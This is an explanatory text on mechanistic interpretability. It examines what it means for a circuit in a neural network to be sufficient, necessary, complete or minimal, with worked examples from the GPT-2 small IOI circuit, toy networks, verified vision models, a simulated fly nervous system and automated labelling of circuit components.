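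Chen and colleagues proved that a circuit must include every part of an OR gate to pass the removal test, but they assumed that each gate feeds directly into the output. Here the OR feeds into an AND. GPT-2 small may well contain this arrangement. Chen and colleagues found that the backup name movers receive input from several S-inhibition heads, all four of which are in the naive IOI circuit. Removing the naive circuit would therefore also deprive the backups of this input, so the naive circuit might pass the removal test even though it lacks all eight backups.

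### Inclusion of every relevant parameter

Chang and Bergen's definition is the strictest. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, and a complete circuit includes every relevant parameter. This covers backups, because a backup affects the behaviour in some version of the model where the main route is ablated.

Chang and Bergen derive both sufficiency and necessity from this. No parameter outside the complete circuit affects the behaviour in any ablated version of the model, so switching these parameters off one at a time preserves the behaviour, even when only the circuit is still running. The circuit is therefore sufficient. If the circuit is ablated first, the remaining parameters still have no effect on the behaviour, so the model does no better than a fully ablated one. The circuit's parameters are therefore jointly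 necessary.

The same argument works after ablating any subset K of the circuit, so a circuit that is complete in this sense also meets Wang and colleagues' criterion. The converse is false. In Niels and Iván's network with the constants, {A} meets Wang and colleagues' criterion, but the +1 node is relevant because adding it to {A} ruins the output. Chang and Bergen's definition would require both constants, even though they cancel whenever the network is intact.

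The derivation is exact only if "no effect" means none at all. Real components usually have small effects, and these can add up. If each of the 118 heads of GPT-2 small that are not in the IOI circuit could change the score by 0.02, switching them all off could change it by as much as 2.36. The definition also covers ablations of the whole model, whose 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Chang and Bergen say that checking them all is often intractable, and suggest that testing sufficiency and necessity may be more helpful.

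Chang and Bergen don't claim completeness for their own subnetworks, which predict each token only from the one before it. In Pythia 1B, they found such a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. On its own, it closely matches these simple predictions. Ablating it badly damages the model's language modelling, while ablating a random subnetwork of the same size has almost no effect. But the ablation result concerns the model's predictions in general, not the simple ones specifically. Chang and Bergen point out that other parameters might also be able to make the simple predictions. This doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to provide a small, understandable base to which researchers can add other circuits.

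### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model reached its output on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. The reproduction is imperfect, so for each prompt they add the missing amounts back as error nodes. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but nothing leads into an error node, so the tracing stops there. A high completeness score means most of the influence in the graph comes from features and input tokens that a researcher can examine.

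The graph's completeness score measures how much of the model's computation the chosen features describe. It doesn't involve ablating a circuit and comparing the result with the model. A backup component that is inactive on the prompt has no node in the graph, so leaving it out can't lower the score. Matching outputs also don't guarantee matching mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues separately perturb features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

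The graphs also omit how the model computes its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues hold these patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

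The same omission would matter in the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Even with a high completeness score, an attribution graph could trace how the model copied "Mary" to the output but would not explain why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

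## Minimality: nothing in the circuit is superfluous

A circuit can be faithful and complete and still contain superfluous parts, as the whole model usually does. Tests of minimality may remove a single component, a single component after several others, or a whole group at once, and a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

### Ablating the IOI heads

Under the criterion of Wang and colleagues, each component v must have a high minimality score for at least one set K:

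|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

This formula comes from the caption of their results chart. The main text has |F(C \ {v}) − F(C \ K)|, which is probably a misprint, because it gives the wrong answer in their own example. In that example, the model has two parallel chains, C1 and C2, and C contains both. Let v be a component of C1, and let K be C2. The circuit works without v because C2 remains, and it works without K because C1 remains, so both terms in the main text's formula are 1 and v scores 0. The caption's formula compares C1 without v, which scores 0, with C1 intact, which scores 1, so v scores 1. Wang and colleagues go on to describe this second comparison.

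If K were not removed first, the other chain would still do the task whenever a component was removed from one chain, and every component would look superfluous. For most of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues chose K from the other heads in the same class. The table gives six of their results, with each change as a percentage of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

| Head v | Class | Heads already ablated (K) | Circuit's score before ablating v | After | Change |
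|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.9 | induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.6 | name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | all name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head scores at least 1%, and all but two score more than 3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not interpret irrelevant heads, though some heads contribute little individually. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 score lowest, each changing the logit difference by only 0.04. It's hard to say whether such a small change is meaningful without knowing what an irrelevant head would score. Wang and colleagues also report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

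K is empty for only one head, 9.9. The other 25 scores come from circuits already missing at least one head, so they are weak evidence of how much each head matters in the intact circuit.

The score also ignores the direction of the change. Ablating name mover 9.6 after the other two raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, so the head was lowering the score at that point, yet it passes the test. The negative name movers may be responsible. Wang and colleagues found that once all three name movers are removed from the full model, the negative heads lower the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even raises it. Ignoring direction is reasonable if "superfluous" means that a component has no influence, but less so if it means that the circuit would do just as well, or better, without the component.

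### Parts that cancel out

The minimality criterion can also miss superfluous nodes, as it does in the network with two cancelling constants that Niels and Iván use against the completeness criterion. With zero ablation, removing either constant spoils the output, so the circuit {A, +1, −1} meets Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion. But removing both constants leaves {A}, which does the task equally well. Both circuits are also faithful and complete, so even all three criteria together can't detect that the larger one has two superfluous nodes. Niels and Iván suggest calculating the score for every subset of nodes, not only for single nodes. Mean ablation would also solve the problem, provided the two outputs are constant.

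The same example shows that minimality depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Merging +1 and −1 gives a single node O, which always outputs 0. Removing O never changes the score, so {A, O} isn't minimal. Splitting O into two nodes makes the circuit minimal, although the computation is the same. A finer division can also expose removable parts. If a further node adds the two constants together before A's output joins them, removing that node is harmless, and the full circuit is no longer minimal.

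A claim of minimality holds only at a stated level of description. The IOI result concerns whole heads and doesn't show that every part of each head is needed. In the subject-verb circuit that Yao and colleagues studied, the attention head was necessary, but ablating 255 of its 256 output dimensions slightly improved the model's preference for the right verb.

### Comparison with edges that should not matter

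Shi and colleagues address the question of how small an effect is too small. Their minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with edges that probably do nothing. For an edge e, they first measure how much its removal changes the circuit's score on each input, ignoring the sign so that opposite changes can't cancel, and average the result:

δ(e, C) = E | score of C − score of C without e |

For comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output to the circuit, creating what they call an inflated circuit. They remove one of the added edges at random and measure δ again. They repeat this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge does more damage than removing an added edge more than 90% of the time. If they reject this hypothesis, the edge counts as unnecessary, and one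 unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. They make the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of edges they test, because running many tests would otherwise produce false alarms.

The two synthetic circuits pass, as do the induction and docstring circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits fail.

Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest δ. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness until it had lost about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit until it had lost about a fifth. Faithfulness didn't change steadily in the IOI circuit, which they link to the negative name movers. A few edges could also be removed from the docstring circuit without reducing faithfulness, although it had passed the minimality test. They explain that the added edges in that small model have almost no effect, so nearly any edge looks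 important by comparison.

The IOI failure is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because Shi and colleagues remove single edges from the intact circuit without first ablating a set K. Wang and colleagues deliberately included eight backup name movers in the circuit, and edges to and from a backup may have little effect while the name movers are working. Some of the removable fifth of edges could therefore connect to backups that a complete circuit needs.

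The comparison also assumes that the added paths are irrelevant. If the circuit is incomplete, a random path may add something the circuit lacks. Removing an edge from that path would then have a real effect, and the circuit's own edges would look less important by comparison.

### Four strengths of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four kinds of minimal circuit, all of which must pass a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within some tolerance of the model's. This requirement is stricter than Wang and colleagues' criterion, which an unfaithful circuit can meet, as {A3} does in the five-part toy network.

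The paper illustrates the definitions with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Node | Output |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 | x1 |
| v3 | x1 |
| v4 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0 |

The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the result is x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 for every input.

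| Strength | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one component breaks the circuit | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v1, but it isn't locally minimal because v6 is superfluous. The paper's own example, v1 to v5, is both quasi-minimal and locally minimal, so it doesn't distinguish the two definitions. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} fails if it loses any one node, yet still works if it loses v2 and v3 together. It has the same defect as {A, +1, −1}, so Niels and Iván's counterexample is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

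Neither component can be removed from {v2, v4}, since v2 alone gives x1 and v4 alone gives x1 ⊕ x2. But v1 alone gives the same output as the pair. Subset-minimality only rules out smaller circuits inside the given one, so the smallest circuit may consist of entirely different components.

Each form of minimality in the table implies those above it, but Wang and colleagues' criterion doesn't fit into this order. The full XOR network is quasi-minimal but fails their criterion, because v6 has no effect for any K. The circuit with two parallel chains meets their criterion but isn't quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks it. The difference comes from K, which lets a component count as needed even if it is needed only after others are removed. Local minimality and the two stricter forms rule out a full backup in the circuit, although completeness requires one.

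### Searching for a minimal circuit

Stronger forms of minimality require more tests of whether a candidate is faithful during the search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares several search algorithms. In the table, n is the number of components in the model.

| Search | Tests, in order of magnitude | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | log n | returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
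| One greedy pass | n | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | n² | returns a locally minimal circuit |

The paper credits the idea of quasi-minimality and the binary search to Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One way to run such a search is to list the components in some order and delete them from the end of the list. The whole model is faithful and the empty circuit presumably isn't, so at some point one deletion must turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point, which takes about eight tests for the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. However, the result guarantees only that one component in the circuit matters.

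A greedy pass starts with the whole model and considers each component once, deleting it if the rest remains faithful. Repeating the pass until no deletion succeeds guarantees local minimality, but can take up to about 12,000 tests for 156 components. The result can still be much larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In the XOR network, a greedy search can delete only v6 from the full set, and removing any other single node after that changes the output. The search therefore ends with five nodes, whatever order it follows, although one would be enough.

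This can't happen if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that some group S could still be removed from the result without making it unfaithful. Removing only one component of S leaves a circuit that contains the faithful circuit without S, so by monotonicity it is faithful too. When the search considered that component, the circuit still contained everything in the final result, so removing the component would have left it faithful then as well, and the search would have removed it.

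Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, because adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful. It isn't monotonic under the usual test on the IOI task either. The naive circuit of 13 heads comes within 0.1 of the model's score, while the circuit of 26 heads that contains it has a gap of 0.46. With any tolerance between these values, adding the other 13 heads turns a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. A greedy search with an ordinary faithfulness score therefore isn't guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit in a model with components like the negative name movers.

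*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that one combination of tests is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass if components are added to it. The circuit must match the model, within a tolerance, for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by a small amount in each pixel. It must also match when the components outside it take any values they could have on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its imposed value with the one it computes, which the test has already covered.

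The proof also requires that any mixture of values from different inputs count as a state the network can reach. This is a demanding condition because the components of a real network respond to the same input, so their values tend to vary together.

### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. Finding the smallest requires a search over whole circuits, and a network of n components has 2^n of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a shortcut based on blocking sets. A group of components is a blocking set if no circuit that leaves out the whole group is faithful. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it makes the whole model unfaithful, so one removal test is enough to identify it.

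Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. A smallest set that meets this condition is called a minimum hitting set, and the paper proves that, with a monotonic test, it is also a smallest faithful circuit. Conversely, a minimum hitting set of all faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

The five-part toy network, with output (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4), illustrates this if "faithful" means scoring the full 2. Its smallest blocking sets are {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}. A hitting set needs A1, A2 and either A3 or A4, so the two smallest sufficient circuits are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. Conversely, both circuits contain A1, so {A1} hits them both and is a smallest blocking set. The smallest sufficient circuit and the smallest blocking set are therefore linked, though their sizes can differ greatly.

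The search removes each component from the model individually, then each pair, and so on. It records the groups whose removal breaks faithfulness and skips any group that contains one already recorded. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set of the groups found so far. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, so if the set is itself a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists.

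Finding the smallest circuit is still hard with this method. If a network's output is on only when all of its OR gates are on, and each gate reads some of the components, then a sufficient circuit must contain at least one input to each gate. The smallest sufficient circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set of the gates' inputs. Any hitting set problem can be written as a network of this kind, so a fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve the hitting set problem quickly. That problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Monotonicity doesn't help, because adding a component to this network never switches its output off. Modern solvers can still often handle the hitting sets that arise in practice.

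### Certified circuits in vision models

The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* use small image classifiers and a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. To compare a circuit with its model, the paper joins a copy of the circuit to the model so that both receive the same input, then uses the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. The components are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

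The table compares two greedy searches that replace everything outside the circuit with zero. One checks faithfulness on sampled inputs, and the other uses the verifier to prove it for the whole region. The figures are averages over 100 batches, with one circuit per batch.

| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
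|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled search takes less than a second. Its circuits are slightly smaller, but most of them fail somewhere in the region, so they are smaller partly because the test is easier to pass. The size of a minimal circuit depends on what counts as faithful, so two sizes are comparable only if the tests are the same.

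A second experiment varies the replacement values instead of the inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed faithful for all the values that components outside the circuit could take, while all the certified circuits did, by construction. The certified circuits were about the same size on average, and smaller on MNIST, where they had 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. So a component can be superfluous under one kind of ablation and needed under another.

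The paper compares strengths of minimality on circuits that must meet both kinds of guarantee at once. The binary search finished first but returned larger circuits than the slower greedy search. The search for blocking sets, limited to groups of at most three components, was the slowest. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit equaled the lower bound from the blocking sets, which proves that no smaller circuit meets both guarantees. The networks tested were far smaller than current language models, and the paper acknowledges that verification doesn't yet scale to models that large.

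### Whether the smallest set is unique and stable

A unique smallest circuit doesn't rule out other ways of doing the task. In the XOR network, the smallest circuit, {v1}, is unique, but four other circuits, none of which contains v1, are also subset-minimal: {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest sets of attention heads sufficient for the IOI task in six language models. One is OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The other five share an architecture and training recipe and differ only in the random seed. All six get at least 98.9% of the prompts right.

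He and colleagues pair each prompt with a donor prompt in which the other name repeats, so that the right answer changes. At the last token, they give a set of heads the outputs those heads had on the donor prompt. The set counts as sufficient if the model then prefers the donor's answer on more than a fraction τ of prompt pairs. The rest of the model keeps running, so this isn't a keep-only test, and like Yao and colleagues' measure, it tests the weaker kind of sufficiency. Because it intervenes only at the last token, it also excludes heads that act only earlier in the sentence, such as the duplicate token heads, which helps to explain why the sets are so much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit.

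With τ at 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads, and each of the other five models needs two. He and colleagues tested all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. No pair of heads was sufficient in GPT-2 small, and exactly one was in each of the other models. This is strong evidence that those five pairs are unique, because every possible pair was tested. The evidence that GPT-2 small's set of three is unique is weaker. It is the only sufficient triple among the 14 most influential heads, but those heads form only 364 of the model's 487,344 possible triples.

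The size of the smallest set is less stable than its uniqueness suggests. With τ at 0.95, models that differ only in their seed need either two or three heads. He and colleagues also followed one model through the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. At the same threshold, its smallest set among the candidate heads grew from two to three and then shrank back to two, only because the best pair's success rate fell below 0.95 and then rose above it again. The model's accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2% throughout.

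The size of a minimal circuit is a whole number, so it can increase from two heads to three when a success rate changes by only a fraction of a percentage point. Such an increase doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism changed much. Reporting the success rates of the best pair and the best triple would make this clear.

Small networks trained on a simple task show a similar spread. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. With τ at 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network.

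### The cost of proving a minimum

A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one sufficient set of three, no matter how they find it. Showing that fewer would not be enough requires ruling out every set of fewer than three heads.

He and colleagues measured the difference in seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on IOI and two other tasks. They ran live interventions until the evidence for a claim met a fixed standard, under which a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Claims that some set of k heads is enough took 32 to about 45,000 interventions, depending mainly on how far the set's success rate was above the threshold. Ruling out every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000, with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs per model.

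The two kinds of evidence gave an exact size for the smallest set of heads in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling a country's capital, the smallest set had exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

The common practice of estimating success rates on one batch of prompts is much less reliable. In the six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the success rate of the best set, so that no set was sufficient. At least one set still appeared sufficient 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The more sets a researcher tries, the more likely one is to do well by luck, so reported minimum sizes tend to be too small.

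### A minimal circuit in a simulated fly

The distinction between a smallest set and a set that can't shrink also matters in neuroscience, where researchers look for small sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examined a published circuit of 148 neurons from a 4,604-neuron simulation of walking in flies. They fixed in advance the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons whose rhythm they measured, so only the three remaining interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167, could be removed.

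They ran each reduced circuit with 32 parameter sets that they had not used in the search. The loss in the table is the drop in a score for rhythmic motor activity, compared with the full simulation.

| Interneurons kept, besides the fixed 145 | Average loss | Worst loss | Runs that still count as walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0 of 32 |
| any one of the three | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0 of 32 |
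| any two of the three | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0 of 32 |
| all three | 0.017 | 0.332 | 32 of 32 |
| all three, plus neuron 86 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 32 of 32 |

All seven smaller combinations of the three interneurons fail, so the circuit is subset-minimal, given the fixed neurons. The deletions do not show whether it is the smallest possible circuit, because they tested only three of the simulation's 4,459 neurons outside the fixed set singly, and only three of the roughly 9.9 million pairs those neurons form. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to deletions from the published circuit.

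The three neurons seem special. Each belongs to a left-right pair of the same type, and replacing any of them with its partner destroyed the rhythm. Random sets of 221 neurons produced the rhythm if and only if they included the three.

Whether a circuit is unique depends on the tolerance. Mahdavi and colleagues allow an average loss of 0.05, and at that level they found no other circuit of the same size. Replacing neuron 1167 with neuron 86 gives an average loss of 0.078, so the altered circuit would pass at a tolerance of 0.10. If the 0.05 limit applied to the worst run instead of the average, the original circuit's three interneurons would no longer be enough, and neuron 86, which is superfluous by the average, would be needed.

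## Which claim a sentence about a circuit makes

Researchers sometimes write that a circuit performs a task, underlies a behaviour or explains how a model works, without using the words "sufficient", "necessary", "complete" or "minimal". Readers then have to work out which of the four claims this is before they can check the evidence for it.

### From wording to claim

| Typical wording | Claim | Evidence to look for |
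|---|---|---|
| "performs the task", "recovers the behaviour" | sufficiency | keep-only test |
| "the model relies on", "needs", "depends on" | necessity (individual for one component, joint for a set) | removal test |
| "this is how the model does it" | completeness | circuit and model compared after ablating many sets K |
| "each head plays a part", "the minimal circuit" | minimality | ablation of each component, alone or after others |
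| "is responsible for", "underlies" | ambiguous | whichever tests the paper reports |
| "contributes to", "is involved in" | weaker than all four | any change in the output after an intervention |

What a sentence claims about a circuit often depends on its grammatical subject. "These heads perform the task" is about the heads by themselves, so a keep-only test can support it. "The model performs the task with these heads" is about the intact model, and most readers will take it to mean that nothing else important is involved. That is a completeness claim, which a keep-only test can't establish.

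"Is responsible for" does not indicate which claim is meant. In the five-part toy network, {A1, A2, A3} produces the full output alone, while removing {A1, A3, A4} reduces the output to zero. A writer could call either set responsible for the output, but would mean something different in each case. Neither set contains every part the network uses.

Saying that a component "contributes to" a behavior is a weak claim. The name movers in GPT-2 small contribute to the answer, although ablating all three barely lowers the score. The negative name movers also contribute, by making the right answer less likely.

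Writing "the circuit for this task" instead of "a circuit for this task" may suggest that there is only one. A good keep-only score doesn't support that further claim. But "the circuit" can also just mean the one the paper has described, so readers have to judge from context.

Even technical terms need checking, because their meanings vary. "Minimal" can mean any of the four strengths that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes, and a researcher who removed one head at a time has tested local minimality at most. "Sufficient" varies too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common pattern in which researchers patch a set of components, see the average output change and then call the set "the mechanism". They say this shows that the set is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary or unique. Sufficiency to shift the output is a much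 weaker claim than sufficiency to reproduce the behaviour. Damaging a component also shifts the output, so this result belongs in the last row of the table.

### Sentences from the IOI paper

The abstract and introduction of Wang and colleagues' paper contain several kinds of claim.

| Words | Place | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| "an explanation for how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task" | abstract | completeness |
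| "remaining gaps in our understanding" | abstract | a limit on completeness |
| "responsible for completing the task" | introduction | ambiguous |
| "completes the bulk of this task" | introduction | sufficiency, with a loose tolerance |
| "uses 7 categories of heads" | introduction | minimality, for classes of heads |

The first phrase makes the strongest claim because it is about GPT-2 small rather than the circuit. The greedy search for missing parts counts against it, and the abstract acknowledges the gaps. "The bulk" fairly describes a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's score.

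The paper uses "responsible for" to explain what a circuit is, so the term "circuit" is ambiguous in the same way. The introduction later resolves the ambiguity by defining each of the three criteria in one line. Faithfulness, for example, means that "the circuit can perform the task as well as the whole model". This definition doesn't quite match the formula, |F(M) − F(C)|, because a circuit that outperformed the model would satisfy it but score poorly on the formula.

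The full sentence's claim that the circuit uses the seven categories to implement its algorithm fits five of them. The exceptions are the backup name movers, which contribute mostly after an ablation, and the negative name movers, which work against the algorithm's answer.

After the introduction, Wang and colleagues write that GPT-2 small "relies" on detecting duplicates to tell the two names apart. This is a necessity claim about a step in the computation. Neither the abstract nor the introduction states outright that the model needs the circuit. To test the claim about duplicates, they added a short sentence to the input that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John hands something over. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

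The comparison is good evidence that repetition affects the model's output, but it doesn't show which heads detect the repetition. The model still ranked the right name higher in about three-quarters of the altered sentences, so it must also use other cues.

### The blanks in a full claim

"The 26 heads are sufficient for IOI" is clearly a claim about sufficiency, but it is too vague to test because a full claim must specify at least five details.

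| Blank | In the IOI paper |
|---|---|
| Which set? | 26 attention heads, at particular token positions |
| Which behaviour, on which inputs? | the logit difference between two names, in sentences from 15 templates |
| What replaces the ablated parts? | their average output on sentences with three unrelated names |
| What keeps running outside the set? | all MLPs, embeddings and normalisation steps |
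| What tolerance? | none fixed in advance; the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56 |

Changing any of these can make a true claim false, as ablating the MLPs too probably would here.

Mahdavi and colleagues, who studied the simulated fly, would add two more blanks. One is the score of the empty circuit, which contains only the fixed input and output neurons. In one simulation, where every connection is excitatory, those neurons alone reproduced most of the response, so almost any circuit was sufficient, and the researchers' search for a good one did no better than removing neurons at random.

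The other is the search budget, or how much the researchers searched. It matters most for minimality, because "we found no smaller circuit" is informative only if they searched thoroughly. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' own search methods recovered the published walking circuit with only one random seed in four.

### One vague sentence made precise

The sentence "The 26 heads are responsible for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small" could mean any of the four claims in the table. The first four blanks are filled as above, and the tolerance is 0.5, chosen here for illustration.

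| Claim | Precise sentence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | With all other heads ablated, the 26 heads score within 0.5 of the full model's 3.56. | a score below 3.06 or above 4.06 |
| Joint necessity | With the 26 heads ablated, the model scores at most 0.5 more than it does with every head ablated. | a higher score from the remaining heads |
| Completeness | After ablating any set K of the 26 heads in both, the circuit and the model score within 0.5 of each other. | one set K with a larger gap |
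| Minimality | Ablating any one of the 26 heads moves the circuit's score more than 0.5 away from the model's. | one head whose loss leaves the circuit within 0.5 |

Existing results are enough to judge most of these claims. Sufficiency holds if the circuit's score is 3.10, as in the paper's main text, but not if it is 2.62, as in the appendix. Completeness fails because one set K produced a gap of 3.09. Minimality fails because the circuit scores 3.13 without negative name mover 11.10. Joint necessity probably holds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the remaining heads lower the score once the circuit is removed, though they used a different kind of ablation.

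The minimality claim in the table is stricter than Wang and colleagues' own, which lets K vary. One suitable K per head is enough to confirm theirs, but refuting it for even one head would mean trying every K among the roughly 34 million subsets of the other 25 heads. By contrast, a single K can refute completeness, but confirming it requires testing every K.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to ask what makes an explanation of a network good. Following Karl Popper, they require it to yield testable predictions. Following David Deutsch, they also prefer explanations that are hard to vary. They define this as being at a local maximum of

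log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. If an explanation is at such a maximum, no small edit to it gains more in fit than it costs in complexity.

The claim that a circuit "is responsible for" a behavior can be reinterpreted to fit the results. If the keep-only test fails, the writer can say they meant necessity, and if the removal test fails, they can say they meant sufficiency. Choosing a tolerance after seeing the results also lets the writer protect the claim. Writers can prevent this by stating in advance which observation would refute the claim.

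By the same formula, listing the backup heads is worth the added complexity mainly if the data include runs with the name movers ablated.

### Labels for components

None of the four tests checks whether a component's label is accurate, because F depends on which components are running, not on their names. If Wang and colleagues had called their name movers "grammar heads", every faithfulness, completeness and minimality score would be the same.

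A label such as "name mover" is a separate claim about what a component does, so it needs its own test. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues checked that the heads attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. For the induction and duplicate token heads, they tested what the heads pass on to the S-inhibition heads. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and hardly anything about which name it is.

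Finding and verifying a circuit does not establish what role each node plays, as *ADAG* (2026) points out. The paper presents a system that uses a language model to describe those roles, and several other groups have automated the same step.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to sort the features in an attribution graph into named groups. To score a group's description, they gave a language model ten texts and asked it to pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would get 50% right. The automatic groups scored 81.7% when the pipeline was given the 50 most influential features. Groups made by people scored 81.8%, and random groups scored 54.7%.

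This score measures how well a description predicts when features are active, not whether they affect the answer, so Patel and colleagues tested their effect separately. On prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 cases. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it. The drop is evidence that the answer partly depends on the group, which is a form of individual necessity. A group could pass this test without having an accurate description, or the reverse.

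A better causal test of the label "Texas" would replace the group with one for another state and check whether the model names that state's capital. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran 44,596 entity-swap interventions, and their labelled groups did better than both random groups and groups matched for influence. They note that researchers often don't test automatic labels causally.

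### A summary written by a language model

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language models a circuit and asked them to explain it. Their agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It proposes a role for the component, designs an intervention to test the proposal and tries again if the test refutes it. It then summarises how information flows through the circuit and what task it performs. The benchmark has 84 circuits in small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations are known.

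One of these transformers computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A correct summary would be that the first MLP marks each "x", and that a head in the next layer averages the marks. The wording table makes it possible to separate the claims in such a summary:

- "The circuit computes the fraction of x's" is a sufficiency claim.
- "The model does this by marking each x and then averaging" is a completeness claim, because it presents the two steps as the whole method.
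- "The MLP marks each x" is a label.

The summary makes no necessity claim, and it suggests minimality only by giving each of the two components a job.

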